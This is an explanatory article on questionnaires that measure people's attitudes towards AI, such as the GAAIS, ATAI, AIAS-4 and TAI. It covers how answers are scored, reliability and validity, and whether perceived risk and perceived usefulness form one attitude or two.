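# Measuring Perceived Risk and Usefulness of AI with General-Attitude Scales

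## What is a general-attitude scale, and how do answers become a score?

A general-attitude scale is a short questionnaire that measures how people evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) as a category, rather than one product or use. For example, participants in an experiment might read several accounts of AI systems causing harm, such as a hiring program that rejects women or a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice. They then rate a few statements about how risky, useful and appealing AI is. The researchers average the ratings and report the result as the participants' attitude to AI. Whether that description is right depends on what the ratings measure and how much the accounts influenced the score.

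Published studies come close to this arrangement. Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave each of 180 participants three accounts of AI wrongdoing based on real incidents, then asked about blame and harm in each case, but not about AI in general. Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, had 295 people sort faces into real and synthetic using guidance that was wrong half the time. Some participants believed the guidance came from an AI, and others believed it came from humans. They completed the General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS), a 20-item questionnaire, only after this task. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) also has its attitude items in a closing survey, after the final measures of belief and behaviour.

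### Attitudes, items and answers

In psychology, an attitude is a person's overall evaluation of something. *Attitudes towards AI* (Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues, 2024) follows a long tradition of dividing it into what a person thinks, feels and is inclined to do. An item is a statement about some part of that evaluation. The GAAIS, printed in full in *The General Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale (GAAIS)* (Schepman and Rodway, 2022), includes items that express a belief ("There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence"), a feeling ("I find Artificial Intelligence sinister") and a wish ("I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job").

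Respondents mark each item on an agreement scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and researchers code the answers from 1 to 5. Some questionnaires have seven steps instead, so a mean of 4 is favourable on a five-point scale but neutral on a seven-point one. Averaging the codes also assumes, for convenience, that the step from "neutral" to "agree" is the same size as the step from "agree" to "strongly agree". Schepman and Rodway treated the answers as ordered categories in their factor analysis but averaged them to compute scores.

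Respondents also need to know what they are rating, since "AI" could mean a film recommender or a weapon. Stein and colleagues consider the opening instruction, which explains the term, integral to their questionnaire. The GAAIS instruction describes AI as devices that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Even with a shared definition, a general attitude is a poor guide to opinions about particular uses. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* (2026) cites a representative German survey of 71 AI tasks in which the balance of risk and benefit varied with context. Respondents saw using AI to decide legal cases as high in risk and low in benefit to society.

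A subscale is a group of items that researchers score together because the items measure one part of the attitude. The GAAIS has a Positive subscale with 12 items and a Negative subscale with 8.

### Usefulness, risk and appreciation

The idea of perceived usefulness comes from research on office software. In *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, Davis (1989) defined it as a person's belief that a particular system would improve their performance at work. Perceived usefulness and perceived ease of use became core parts of the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory of why people take up new technology. TheoryHub's *Technology Acceptance Model* traces perceived usefulness to the psychologist Albert Bandura, who held that people act when they expect a good outcome.

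General AI scales broaden Davis's concept from one system to a whole category, and from one's own job to society. Someone can agree that AI "can provide new economic opportunities for this country" and still expect to lose their own job to it. *Beyond Risk Reduction* measures expected benefits in daily life, such as convenience and lower costs, whereas *A double-edged impact of AI literacy on consumers' willingness* measures "perceived social good" with items such as "Artificial intelligence can benefit society". Both are perceived usefulness in the broad sense, the belief that AI benefits oneself or society, but one can change without the other.

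Perceived risk is the belief that AI may cause harm, including how likely and how serious the harm is. Meier and Song (2025), in *Question Order Effects in Multidimensional Risk Perception Measurement*, describe how researchers added feelings such as dread and worry to likelihood and seriousness. They use a 13-item scale, applicable to many hazards, that measures four things separately: how severe the consequences would be, how the hazard makes people feel, how likely it is to occur, and how likely a person is to suffer if exposed to it.

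The GAAIS does not separate how likely a harm is from how severe it would be. A respondent who agrees that "Artificial Intelligence might take control of people" may think this probable, or may think it unlikely but terrible. Other Negative items concern feelings ("I shiver with discomfort when I think about future uses of Artificial Intelligence") or the conduct of organisations ("Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically"). *Perception of AI-induced occupational replacement risk and withdrawal behavior* distinguishes AI anxiety, a general feeling, from risk perception, a judgement of likelihood and severity. The Negative subscale mixes the two. *Trade-Offs in Deploying Legal AI* makes a related criticism of the wider literature, that most studies record a general sense of riskiness without establishing what it consists of.

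Appreciation means liking, interest or admiration, and a person can feel it for a technology they have no use for. The GAAIS includes appreciation items, such as "Artificial Intelligence is exciting" and "I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do", and scores them in the Positive subscale alongside items about benefits.

"Algorithm appreciation" is something else. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, coined the phrase for people's tendency to rely more on advice when they think it comes from an algorithm. In one experiment 202 participants guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received the advice "163 pounds", and guessed again. For some the label on the advice was an algorithm, for others it was earlier participants; the number was the same. The researchers computed each participant's weight on advice:

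$$\text{weight on advice} = \frac{\text{final guess} - \text{first guess}}{\text{advice} - \text{first guess}}$$

A participant who moves from 150 to 156.5 pounds has gone halfway to 163, which gives a weight of 0.5. The average weight was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. Participants could give the algorithm more weight without liking AI. The preference is also not universal. *In Praise of Computation* reports choices in which people split about equally between a human and an algorithm. Algorithm appreciation and general attitudes to AI do overlap in places. One GAAIS item is about preferring an AI system to a human for routine transactions, and Schepman and Rodway suggest algorithm appreciation as a reason why introverts in their study held more favourable attitudes.

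### From answers to a score

To score the GAAIS, a researcher first checks that the respondent passed the attention check, an extra item that respondents are told to answer with "strongly agree", and leaves that item out of the calculation. The researcher then codes the remaining answers from 1 to 5 and reverses the negative items by subtracting each code from 6, so that 1 becomes 5 and 2 becomes 4. Each subscale score is the mean of its items.

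Here is an invented respondent who has answered three items from each subscale.

| Item | Answer | Code | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive** | | | |
| There are many beneficial applications of Artificial Intelligence | Strongly agree | 5 | 5 |
| I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do | Agree | 4 | 4 |
| I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job | Neutral | 3 | 3 |
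| Positive mean | | | 4.00 |
| **Negative** | | | |
| I find Artificial Intelligence sinister | Strongly disagree | 1 | 5 |
| I think Artificial Intelligence is dangerous | Disagree | 2 | 4 |
| Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people | Agree | 4 | 2 |
| Negative mean | | | 3.67 |

A high score indicates a favourable view of AI on both subscales. "Negative" describes the wording of the items, and their scores are reversed, so a high score means the respondent mostly rejected them. This respondent's Negative score of 3.67 out of 5 therefore reflects a fairly relaxed view of AI, apart from the spying, though the subscale's name suggests worry. The score would go down if the respondent became more afraid of AI.

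Reverse scoring of the Negative subscale confuses researchers as well as readers. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The relationship between medical students' attitudes toward artificial intelligence and their personality*, first write that higher values mean "stronger endorsement of positive or negative views", and a few sentences later that higher scores on either subscale mean more favourable attitudes. Only the second statement fits their scoring. They report that negative attitudes, with a mean of 3.27, "scored more" than positive attitudes, with a mean of 2.50. Under reverse scoring, this means the students lacked enthusiasm but were not especially worried, though the wording suggests hostility. They also report that openness to experience was "positively associated with negative attitudes", meaning that more open students were less troubled by AI's drawbacks. The *Spanish Adaptation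 and Validation of the General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* states explicitly that low Negative scores reflect stronger concern.

Other questionnaires are scored in the opposite direction. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), a higher score on perceived harm means that people see more harm. Comparing results across studies therefore requires checking the direction of each scale.

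Schepman and Rodway advise against averaging all 20 items into one number. A person who strongly agrees with every item, hopeful or fearful, scores 5 on Positive and 1 on Negative, and the average of the two is 3. Someone who is neutral about everything also averages 3. *Mechanisms of nurses' AI use intention formation in Sichuan, Yunnan, and Beijing* nonetheless reports a GAAIS total ranging from 20 to 100.

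Mixing positive and negative wording also helps counter agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement they are shown. Stein and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of positive and negative items to keep this bias from distorting their single score. This works only when the items go into one balanced total. With separate subscales, habitual agreement raises the Positive score and, because negative items are reverse-scored, lowers the Negative one.

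### Why several items, and what alpha measures

A single answer is a noisy measurement. The respondent may misread a word, or hesitate between "neutral" and "agree" and pick one almost at random. In classical test theory, the traditional model behind such scales, each answer is a true value plus a random error. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel when the answers are averaged. The typical error is divided by the square root of the number of items, so averaging four items halves it.

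The model assumes that every item is a fresh repetition of the same measurement. *Scale validation in applied health research* calls this implausible because respondents would have to return to their earlier state of mind after each answer. Meier and Song found in a randomised experiment that people's general rating of a risk moved towards their answers to the specific questions just before it. A more important problem for experiments on AI harm is that averaging removes only errors that point in different directions. If reading about harmful AI lowers every answer by half a point, the mean also falls by half a point, however many items the scale has.

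Researchers usually report the consistency of a scale as Cronbach's alpha. It carries the name of Lee Cronbach, who published it in 1951, although Louis Guttman had derived it earlier, as *Thinking thrice about sum scores, and then some more about measurement* notes. In its standardised form the formula is

$$\alpha = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

where *k* is the number of items and *r* is the average correlation between them. (Ordinary alpha uses covariances in place of correlations, as Cortina (1993) explains, and the results are often close.) Take three items with an average correlation of 0.50. The numerator is 3 × 0.50 = 1.50, the denominator is 1 + 2 × 0.50 = 2.00, and alpha is 0.75. With six items that correlate just as strongly, alpha is 3.00 / 3.50, or 0.86. The items are no more closely related than before; there are simply more of them.

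The formula can also be used to calculate the average correlation between items from alpha and the number of items. Schepman and Rodway report an alpha of 0.88 for the 12 Positive items, which implies an average correlation of only about 0.38. The three perceived-harm items in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* have an alpha of 0.93, which implies an average correlation of about 0.82. A broad set of loosely related statements can therefore have an alpha similar to that of a narrow set of near-equivalents.

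Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, warn that an alpha above 0.90 may mean that some items repeat one another in different words. Alkhadim (2022), in *Cronbach's Alpha and Semantic Overlap Between Items*, gives an example from a motivation questionnaire. Its three items are all about outdoing other students, and their average correlation is 0.749. Alpha is about 0.90, partly because the items share wording. The 14-item perceived-risk scale in *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* has an alpha of 0.97, so some of its items may also repeat one another.

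A high alpha also does not prove that the items measure one thing. Suppose a questionnaire has ten items about benefits and ten about dangers, with correlations of 0.50 between items in the same set and zero between items in different sets. The average correlation over all pairs is about 0.24, and alpha for the 20 items together is 0.86. Most readers would call that good, even though the score mixes two unrelated opinions. In a simulation reported in *Development of a Microsoft Excel tool for applying a factor retention criterion*, alpha also mostly exceeded 0.80, no matter how weakly the dimensions were related.

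A researcher also cannot tell from alpha when in a study participants answered the scale. If everyone's answers drop by the same amount, the correlations between items stay the same, and so does alpha. Pearson and colleagues gave the two GAAIS subscales after their task with the faulty guidance and obtained alphas of 0.91 and 0.85. Schepman and Rodway gave them at the start of a survey and obtained similar alphas of 0.88 and 0.82.

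### Factor analysis and validity

Researchers use factor analysis to find out how many dimensions a set of items has. It identifies groups of items, called factors, whose answers rise and fall together, and gives each item a loading, a number that shows how closely it follows its group. The researchers then choose a name for each group. Schepman and Rodway gave 32 items to 100 people, ran the analysis without specifying the groups in advance, and kept 20 items in two groups. They then tested that structure on 304 new people and found that two factors fitted the answers much better than one.

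Validity is the harder question of whether a score measures what it is meant to measure. A scale has content validity if its items cover all the important parts of the attitude. In the 2022 study, the item "I think artificially intelligent systems make many errors" had a loading of only about 0.3, barely enough to keep it by the usual rule. Schepman and Rodway kept it because dropping it would have left the scale without a question about whether people think AI works reliably. They also thought it might be useful in studies with vignettes about AI fiascos.

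To test convergent validity, researchers check whether scores correlate with measures of related attitudes. The Positive GAAIS correlated at 0.58 with optimism about technology on the Technology Readiness Index, an older questionnaire. The Negative GAAIS correlated at about 0.35 with the index's discomfort and insecurity subscales. These correlations are moderate, which is desirable because a correlation close to 1 would suggest that the new scale duplicated the old one.

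Predictive validity is how well a score predicts what people later do. Davis found that perceived usefulness correlated at 0.63 with participants' self-reported current use of a program and at 0.85 with their own predictions of future use. The higher figure is therefore a correlation between two opinions. A stricter test would measure attitudes first and record behaviour afterwards.

Measurement invariance means that items relate to the underlying attitude in the same way in different groups or at different times. If a translator renders "sinister" with a harsher word, fewer people will agree with the item, and respondents who read that translation will seem to like AI more than they do. Time can have a similar effect even when the wording stays the same. Schepman and Rodway collected their answers in the first half of 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and someone answering today who rates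 the statement about AI making many errors probably has quite different systems in mind.

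## Which scales measure attitudes to AI, and what do their items ask?

At least eight published questionnaires measure attitudes to AI in general, or something close to that. The shortest has four items and the longest 21. Their titles are very similar, but respondents rate quite different things. One scale consists almost entirely of statements about how useful AI is, and another entirely of ratings of how threatening it is. What a study means by "attitude to AI" therefore depends partly on which scale the researchers chose.

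### The GAAIS and its short form

Astrid Schepman and Paul Rodway, psychologists at the University of Chester, built the GAAIS in two steps. For the first step, described in *Initial validation of the general attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence Scale* (2020), they surveyed 100 employees and cut the 32 candidate statements to 20 by dropping those that fit neither or both of the two groups of statements.

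The same participants considered tasks that newspapers had reported AI systems doing, from helping to detect life on other planets to providing psychotherapy for phobias. For each task, they rated how comfortable they were with an AI doing it and how capable they thought AI was compared with humans. Comfort predicted GAAIS scores strongly, and perceived capability predicted them less well. A GAAIS score is therefore a better guide to whether someone wants AI to do things than to whether they think it can. People were less comfortable with tasks that had a strong ethical side than their ratings of AI's ability predicted.

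In their second study, Schepman and Rodway no longer restricted the sample to employees. The 304 UK adults averaged 3.60 on the Positive subscale and 3.10 on the Negative one, compared with 3.60 and 2.93 in the first study. High scores are favourable on both subscales, so these respondents were fairly positive about AI's benefits and close to neutral about its drawbacks.

Item means varied widely around those averages. Respondents gave "I am impressed by what Artificial Intelligence can do" a mean of 4.38, but "I would like to use Artificial Intelligence in my own job" only 2.89, so many evidently admire AI without wanting to use it at work. On the Negative side, the reversed means were 2.67 for "Artificial Intelligence is used to spy on people" and 2.69 for "Organisations use Artificial Intelligence unethically", which means respondents leaned towards agreeing with both. They tended to disagree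 that thinking about future uses of AI made them shiver (3.53). The near-neutral total therefore reflects both suspicion of the organisations that use AI and fairly little dread of AI itself.

On the Negative subscale, "I find Artificial Intelligence sinister" has a factor loading of 0.85 and the shivering item 0.81, whereas the items on spying, unethical organisations and errors have loadings of 0.48, 0.41 and 0.31. The Negative items therefore mostly have dread in common. In an experiment on AI harm, an account of a faulty hiring program gives readers a reason to agree that AI makes many errors and that organisations use it unethically, but no obvious reason to agree with the shivering item. If the answers to the errors and unethical organisations items each worsen by a full point and the other six don't change, the subscale mean falls by only 0.25.

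The 20-item GAAIS is long for a survey that also measures other things. In *Validation of the Short General Attitudes Towards Artificial Intelligence Scale*, Schepman and Rodway (2026) cut it to ten items, keeping both subscales. They chose the items using data from three earlier samples of about 300 people each, combining factor analysis, Rasch analysis and their own judgement of what the items mean. Rasch analysis places people and items on the same line and assumes that a person's likelihood of agreeing with an item depends only on the person's overall attitude and how hard the item is to agree with. Researchers use it to find and remove items that don't fit this model, such as one that young people endorse more readily than old people with the same overall attitude.

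Schepman and Rodway then tested the Short GAAIS-10 on a new representative sample of 500 people in the UK, which brought the total to 1,406. The two short subscales predicted how comfortable people were with seven types of AI application. The new sample dates from 2024, so the scale has also been tested since the release of ChatGPT.

### Scales with four or five items

The Attitude Towards Artificial Intelligence scale (ATAI), by Sindermann and colleagues, has only five items. Its first respondents were mostly students: 461 people in Germany, 413 in China and 84 in the United Kingdom. Two items form an Acceptance subscale, about trusting AI and about its benefit to humanity. The other three form a Fear subscale, about being afraid of AI, job losses and the destruction of humankind. (In a list of rival scales, Stein and colleagues mistakenly attach the names "acceptance" and "fear" to the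 GAAIS.)

Short scales have drawbacks. Grassini (2023), in *Development and validation of the AI attitude scale (AIAS-4)*, objects that the ATAI focuses on extreme outcomes, with items such as "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind". Someone who expects AI to improve cancer screening but make customer service worse has little to agree with. Krägeloh and colleagues (2025), who developed a longer inventory, warn that very short scales are prone to floor and ceiling effects, in which many respondents get the lowest or highest possible score. The scale then cannot distinguish between these respondents or, in an experiment, detect any further change in the same direction.

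The ATAI's alphas are low partly because its subscales are short. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence and its application in psychotherapy*, Nagel, Hollmann and colleagues (2026) cite alphas of 0.65 for Acceptance and 0.66 for Fear. With three items, an alpha of 0.66 implies an average inter-item correlation of about 0.39, so the Fear items correlate with one another as strongly as the 12 Positive GAAIS items do.

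Nagel and colleagues also changed the answer format, from the original ATAI's 0-to-10 agreement scale to a 1-to-5 scale. ATAI means from different studies are therefore comparable only if the format is the same. Other researchers have applied the ATAI's design to chatbots. *Developing and Validating the Chinese Version* adapts two five-item scales about large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, each with two acceptance items and three fear items. The 576 Chinese users in that study also completed the ATAI.

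Grassini's own scale, the AI Attitude Scale (AIAS-4), has four items. Respondents rate how far they agree, from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely agree"), that AI will improve their life, that it will improve their work, that they expect to use it, and that it is good for humanity. The first two items come from Davis's concept of perceived usefulness, and the third comes from intention to use, a concept in the same family of theories. Grassini tried the scale on 230 UK adults, whose mean score was 5.48 (alpha = 0.90), and then on 300 US adults, whose answers fitted a single factor well. Before answering, participants read an overview of AI that mentioned virtual assistants, streaming recommendations, grammar checkers and chatbots, so they were probably thinking of everyday conveniences when they rated AI as a whole.

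The AIAS-4 originally had a fifth, reverse-scored item, "I think AI technology is a threat to humans". It correlated only weakly with the other four items (0.15 to 0.34), and Grassini removed it. This raised the scale's internal consistency (alpha) from 0.83 to 0.90 but left it without any item about risk. Schepman and Rodway had kept their weak item about errors to avoid such a gap.

Grassini's article nonetheless lists "potential risks" among the things the scale captures, and Krägeloh and colleagues describe the threat item as one of the final four. A reader of either description could easily choose the AIAS-4 for a study of perceived risk. If participants read about a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, they could come to see AI as far more dangerous, but their scores would change only if they also expected fewer benefits from it or planned to use it less.

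### Choosing items by plan or by statistical fit

Stein and colleagues planned the content of the ATTARI-12 before they collected any answers. They wrote 24 statements, discussed them, and threw out those that were ambiguous, too specific or too similar to others. Of the 12 that remained, four concern what people think about AI, four what they feel and four what they are inclined to do. Each set of four has two positive and two negative statements. The scale gives one score, running from aversion to enthusiasm.

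They recruited 601 people in the United States and excluded 111, mostly for rushing or failing to describe what the study was about. Among the remaining 490, alpha was 0.93 and the mean score was 3.66 on a five-point scale. All 12 items performed well enough to keep. Scores correlated at 0.60 with attitudes to voice assistants such as Alexa and at 0.68 with attitudes to robots, but were practically unrelated (0.04) to a measure of social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make oneself look good.

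The "behaviour" items record what people say they would do, rather than what they actually do. In a second study, of German students, scores correlated at about 0.60 with interest in a career involving AI, which was also self-reported. Gnambs and colleagues (2025) have since derived a nine-item version about AI in work, healthcare and education, and tested it on 1,083 people in Germany.

By contrast, Krägeloh and colleagues selected items mainly by statistical fit. They began with 96 candidate items, of which 52 were new and 44 came from two questionnaires about robots. They replaced "robot" with "AI" in the older items, using ChatGPT to help with the rewording. In January 2024, 604 US adults answered all 96 items.

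The first Rasch analysis placed positive and negative items on a single scale and repeatedly removed those that fit worst. After 82 removals, only 14 items remained, all positive. The researchers judged this set too one-sided to represent attitudes to AI, so they analysed the 42 positive and 54 negative items separately. This is relevant to whether positive and negative attitudes are opposites. They kept eight items of each kind and named the result the Artificial Intelligence Attitudes Inventory (AIAI). The two sets have alphas of 0.93 and 0.91.

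At the end, the researchers used their judgement to drop one well-fitting item because it stated a fact about AI instead of an attitude, and another, "I feel that if we become over-dependent on AI, something bad might happen", because hardly anyone could disagree with it. The remaining items are more specific than those of the GAAIS. One positive item is "I trust AI to make fair and transparent decisions that affect me or others", and one negative item concerns the loss of privacy. A few, such as "Something bad might happen if AI developed into living beings", still recognisably come from robot research.

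Krägeloh and colleagues wanted to measure attitudes without measuring anxiety, and they criticise the GAAIS for including an item about shivering. But their own inventory also has some emotional wording. Two of its negative items begin "I am afraid that AI will", and another begins "I would hate the idea". The weak correlations between both subscales and general depression, anxiety and stress, at 0.29 or less, are better evidence that the inventory measures attitudes separately from anxiety.

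The AIAI's answer options are also unusual because none is neutral. They run from "not agree at all" through "slightly agree" and "moderately agree" to "completely agree", so the middle option expresses agreement. Respondents with a high-school education or less had a total of 20.49 on the positive subscale, or 2.56 per item. A Positive mean of 2.56 would indicate a mildly unfavourable view on the GAAIS, but on the AIAI it lies between slight and moderate agreement with statements in praise of AI. The AIAI does not reverse-score its negative items, so a high score on that subscale means more concern, whereas on the GAAIS it means less. The published table does not give averages for single items. Its "SD" column contains negative numbers, which are impossible for a standard deviation, so the columns probably hold Rasch statistics under the wrong headings.

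### Scales of threat, anxiety and risk

Kieslich, Lünich and Marcinkowski (2020), in *The Threats of Artificial Intelligence Scale (TAI)*, measure the perceived threats of AI but not its benefits. They argue that people do not perceive a threat from AI in the abstract. A loan applicant, for example, is unlikely to fear the bank's computer itself, but may fear that it will refuse the loan. Their scale therefore lets the researcher choose a domain. Respondents rate how threatening they find AI that performs each of four functions in that domain: recognising something, predicting it, recommending an action, or deciding on the action itself. Each function has three near-synonymous items, for a total of 12, rated from 1 ("non-threatening") to 5 ("very threatening").

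The final sample was 891 members of a German online panel, who answered in autumn 2019. Each rated AI in one domain: loans, hiring or medical treatment. Alphas for the four functions ranged from 0.81 to 0.92. The mean ratings of one item per function follow.

| Function | Loans | Hiring | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect (a default risk, an applicant's suitability, a disease) | 3.04 | 3.17 | 1.84 |
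| Forecast its development | 2.87 | 3.77 | 2.35 |
| Recommend an action | 3.10 | 3.21 | 2.30 |
| Decide on the action | 4.14 | 4.44 | 4.02 |

Respondents rate medical AI that decides on the treatment more than two points higher for threat than medical AI that detects a disease. A single question about how threatening "AI in medicine" is could therefore produce very different answers, depending on which use the respondent has in mind. The problem is worse when a question asks about "AI" without naming a domain.

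Kieslich and colleagues also distinguish threat from fear. They regard threat as a person's judgment, and fear as an emotion that may follow if the person sees no way to cope. They measured fear with three items outside the scale ("afraid", "frightened" and "anxious").

The AI Anxiety Scale, by contrast, measures anxiety about AI. Wang and Wang developed the 21-item scale with 301 respondents. Its four subscales are learning (unease about having to learn to use AI), job replacement, "sociotechnical blindness" (unease about AI being misused or getting out of control) and "AI configuration" (unease about humanlike machines). *Development and Validation of the Scale for Artificial Intelligence Anxiety* (2026), which compares a new scale against it, gives the AI Anxiety Scale's alpha as 0.964. A person can get a high total mainly because they dread having to learn new software, which has little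 to do with whether they think AI is harmful.

Three different scales share the abbreviation AIAS. Wang and Wang use it for their anxiety scale in *Development and validation of an artificial intelligence anxiety scale* (2022), and Stein and colleagues also use it for that scale. Grassini uses it for the AI Attitude Scale, usually with a 4 at the end. A high score on Grassini's scale means that a person likes AI, while a high score on Wang and Wang's means that AI makes them anxious, so anyone who pooled "AIAS" results from different articles without checking would be mixing opposites. *Psychometric validation of the artificial intelligence anxiety scale* introduces the third AIAS, a questionnaire about researchers' anxieties when they use AI tools in academic writing.

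Perceived risk can be broader than threat or anxiety. *Measuring perceived risk in intelligent system interaction* covers self-driving cars and systems that support medical and financial decisions. Factor analyses of answers from 644 people, and then from 639 others, identified six kinds of risk: the probability and severity of harm, worry, poor performance, the cost of operating the system, risk from third parties, and what other people will think of the user. Most general-attitude scales have no items on the last three.

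### What each scale covers

The next table sorts the items of seven scales by their wording. An item counts as risk if it names a harm or danger, even if it begins with "I am afraid", and as fear or dislike if it only expresses a feeling. "Other" covers trust in AI or its developers and comparisons between AI and human performance. The table divides the AI Anxiety Scale into its subscales. The job replacement and sociotechnical blindness subscales concern harms, while the learning and AI configuration subscales concern unease. A few items could go in a neighbouring column, but moving them would not make any two rows alike.

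| Scale | Useful to self | Useful to society | Risk | Fear or dislike | Appreciation | Intention or wish to use | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAAIS (20 items) | 0 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| ATAI (5) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AIAS-4 (4) | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| ATTARI-12 (12) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| AIAI (16) | 0 | 4 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| TAI (12) | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
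| AI Anxiety Scale (21) | 0 | 0 | 2 of 4 subscales | 2 of 4 subscales | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the AIAS-4 includes explicit statements that AI will be useful to the respondent. The GAAIS comes close with items about wanting to use AI in one's own job or daily life, but people can expect a tool to help them and still not want it, or want it out of curiosity. Items about risk make up all of the TAI, almost half of the AIAI, less than a third of the GAAIS and none of the AIAS-4.

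A hypothetical translator uses AI every day and expects it to improve her life and work, but she doesn't trust it and thinks it will put many of her colleagues out of a job. On the AIAS-4, she answers 9 for her life, 9 for her work, 10 for future use and 6 for humanity, a mean of 8.5 out of 10. On the ATAI, with answers from 0 to 10, she gives 3 for trust and 6 for benefit to humankind, so her Acceptance score is 4.5. She gives 7 for being afraid of AI, 5 for the destruction of humankind and 9 for job losses, so her Fear score is 7. Although her answers are consistent across the two scales, researchers using the AIAS-4 would describe her as an enthusiast, while those using the ATAI would describe her as fearful and lukewarm.

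Two studies of "attitude to AI" can therefore disagree without either being wrong. For example, one team might give participants the AIAS-4 after several accounts of AI wrongdoing and find no difference from a control group, while another uses the AIAI and finds a clear difference. The accounts may have changed people's beliefs about danger but not their expectations of usefulness, or the two samples may differ. Nobody can tell which explanation is right unless the studies share a scale.

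### Items written for a single study

Many researchers use none of these scales and write a few statements of their own, typically about how risky and how useful AI is. Stein and colleagues complain that research on attitudes to AI often relies on such ad hoc measures, although they also wrote three items of their own to measure attitudes to voice assistants in their validation study. Respondents placed themselves between pairs of opposites such as "hate it" and "love it", and the three items had an alpha of 0.94.

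Researchers who write their own items can fit the wording exactly to their research question, and three or four items take well under a minute to answer. A team interested in perceived risk can ask respondents to rate separately how likely harm from AI is and how serious it would be, which the GAAIS does not do. It can also distinguish benefits to the respondent from benefits to society, while most published scales cover only benefits to society. For some subjects, no published scale exists. Nagel and colleagues wrote ten statements to measure how people feel about AI in psychotherapy, such as "I could imagine building a therapeutic relationship with an artificial intelligence".

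Items that look sensible individually can measure different things and so make a poor scale. Kieslich and colleagues discuss a measure of fear that other researchers assembled from four questions in a large US survey. Respondents rated how afraid they were of robots that make their own decisions, robots replacing people in the workforce, "artificial intelligence", and people trusting AI to do work. Two of these items concern robots, including one about jobs, another concerns human behaviour, and only one concerns AI in general. An average of the four has no clear meaning, and two people with the same average may be afraid of different things.

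Testing new items properly takes more respondents than most single studies have. Nagel and colleagues ran an exploratory factor analysis on their 205 respondents, dropped two items, and then ran the confirmatory analysis on the same 205. A structure found in one set of answers tends to fit those answers, including their chance patterns, so the good fit is weak evidence. Schepman and Rodway recruited new respondents for the confirmatory analysis, as did Grassini. Nagel and colleagues did compare their items with an existing scale, and scores correlated at 0.45 with ATAI Acceptance and at −0.38 with ATAI Fear. This is about what one would expect if a person's view of AI therapists depends partly on their view of AI in general.

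Items that researchers write themselves also have no earlier results for comparison, while a GAAIS Negative mean of 2.6 can be compared with the 2022 mean of 3.10. In experiments on AI harm, new items may repeat the content of the accounts participants read. If participants have just read about a hiring program that rejects women, their agreement that "AI discriminates against people" may show only that they remember what they read. Researchers who write their own items can also wait until they have seen the answers to decide which items to average, whereas a published scale specifies this in advance.

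Researchers can compromise with little extra effort by giving a published scale with its wording and answer format unchanged, adding two or three items of their own to cover what it leaves out, and reporting the two sets of results separately. The published scale makes the study comparable with others, and the added items address the study's specific question.

In healthcare, researchers are far from sharing a common standard. *Measuring AI-Related Ability, Motivation, and Opportunity Among Healthcare Professionals* (van Treek, Verhagen and colleagues, 2026) reviews studies from January 2020 to June 2025 that measured what might lead health workers and students to accept AI. The reviewers found 49 instruments in 75 studies. For 36 of the instruments, the only evidence of quality was one estimate of reliability and one of validity. There were many standardised questionnaires for attitudes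 to AI and knowledge of it, but few for trust and risk perception, which researchers measured differently from study to study.

The count covers only one profession and includes measures of skill and working conditions as well as attitudes, so it does not show how many attitude scales exist. Van Treek and colleagues recommend that researchers agree on an established set of scales and adapt the items to the AI tool being studied. This is easier for attitudes than for perceived risk, because researchers have not yet agreed on what perceived-risk items should cover. Until they do, a study that reports a change in perceived risk needs to include the full text of its items.

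## Are perceived risk and perceived usefulness one attitude or two?

Two research teams disagree about whether a person's views of AI's benefits and dangers belong in one score. Stein and colleagues, who built the ATTARI-12, treat enthusiasm and aversion as opposite ends of one line. Schepman and Rodway point out that people seem willing to accept AI while having apprehensions about it, so their scale, the GAAIS, has two scores. If Stein and colleagues are right, an account of AI harm that makes AI seem more dangerous should also make it seem less useful, whereas on Schepman and Rodway's view its perceived usefulness may not change.

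### The same statistical pattern under two names

Schepman and Rodway fitted two models to the answers of 304 UK adults, one with a single attitude behind all 20 items and one with two attitudes that may correlate. They compared the models on the expected cross-validation index, which estimates how badly a model would fit a new sample of the same size, so lower is better. The two-factor model did better in both this sample (1.007, against 2.308 for the one-factor model) and a second sample of 300 people (0.862 against 1.700).

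With both subscales scored so that high is favourable, they correlated at 0.397 in the first sample and 0.48 in the second. Two measures of one attitude would correlate at close to 1 if people answered without error. Real answers contain error, which lowers the correlation, but the alphas allow a rough correction:

$$\frac{0.397}{\sqrt{0.88 \times 0.82}} \approx 0.47$$

The same correction raises the second figure to about 0.57. Both figures are still well below 1, so many people could be ambivalent. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the published means, standard deviations and correlation imply that about a third of the first sample scored above the midpoint on Positive and below it on Negative. These people leaned towards agreeing with both the praise and the concerns, though many would be close to the midpoint on at least one scale.

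The ATTARI-12 answers don't fit a single attitude well either. Stein and colleagues used the comparative fit index, on which 1 is perfect and researchers usually want about 0.95. One factor gave 0.85. Allowing for the difference between thinking, feeling and behaviour items raised this only to 0.89. Adding a factor that only the six negatively worded items share raised it to 0.98. (Statisticians call a model with a general factor and extra factors for some of the items a bifactor model.)

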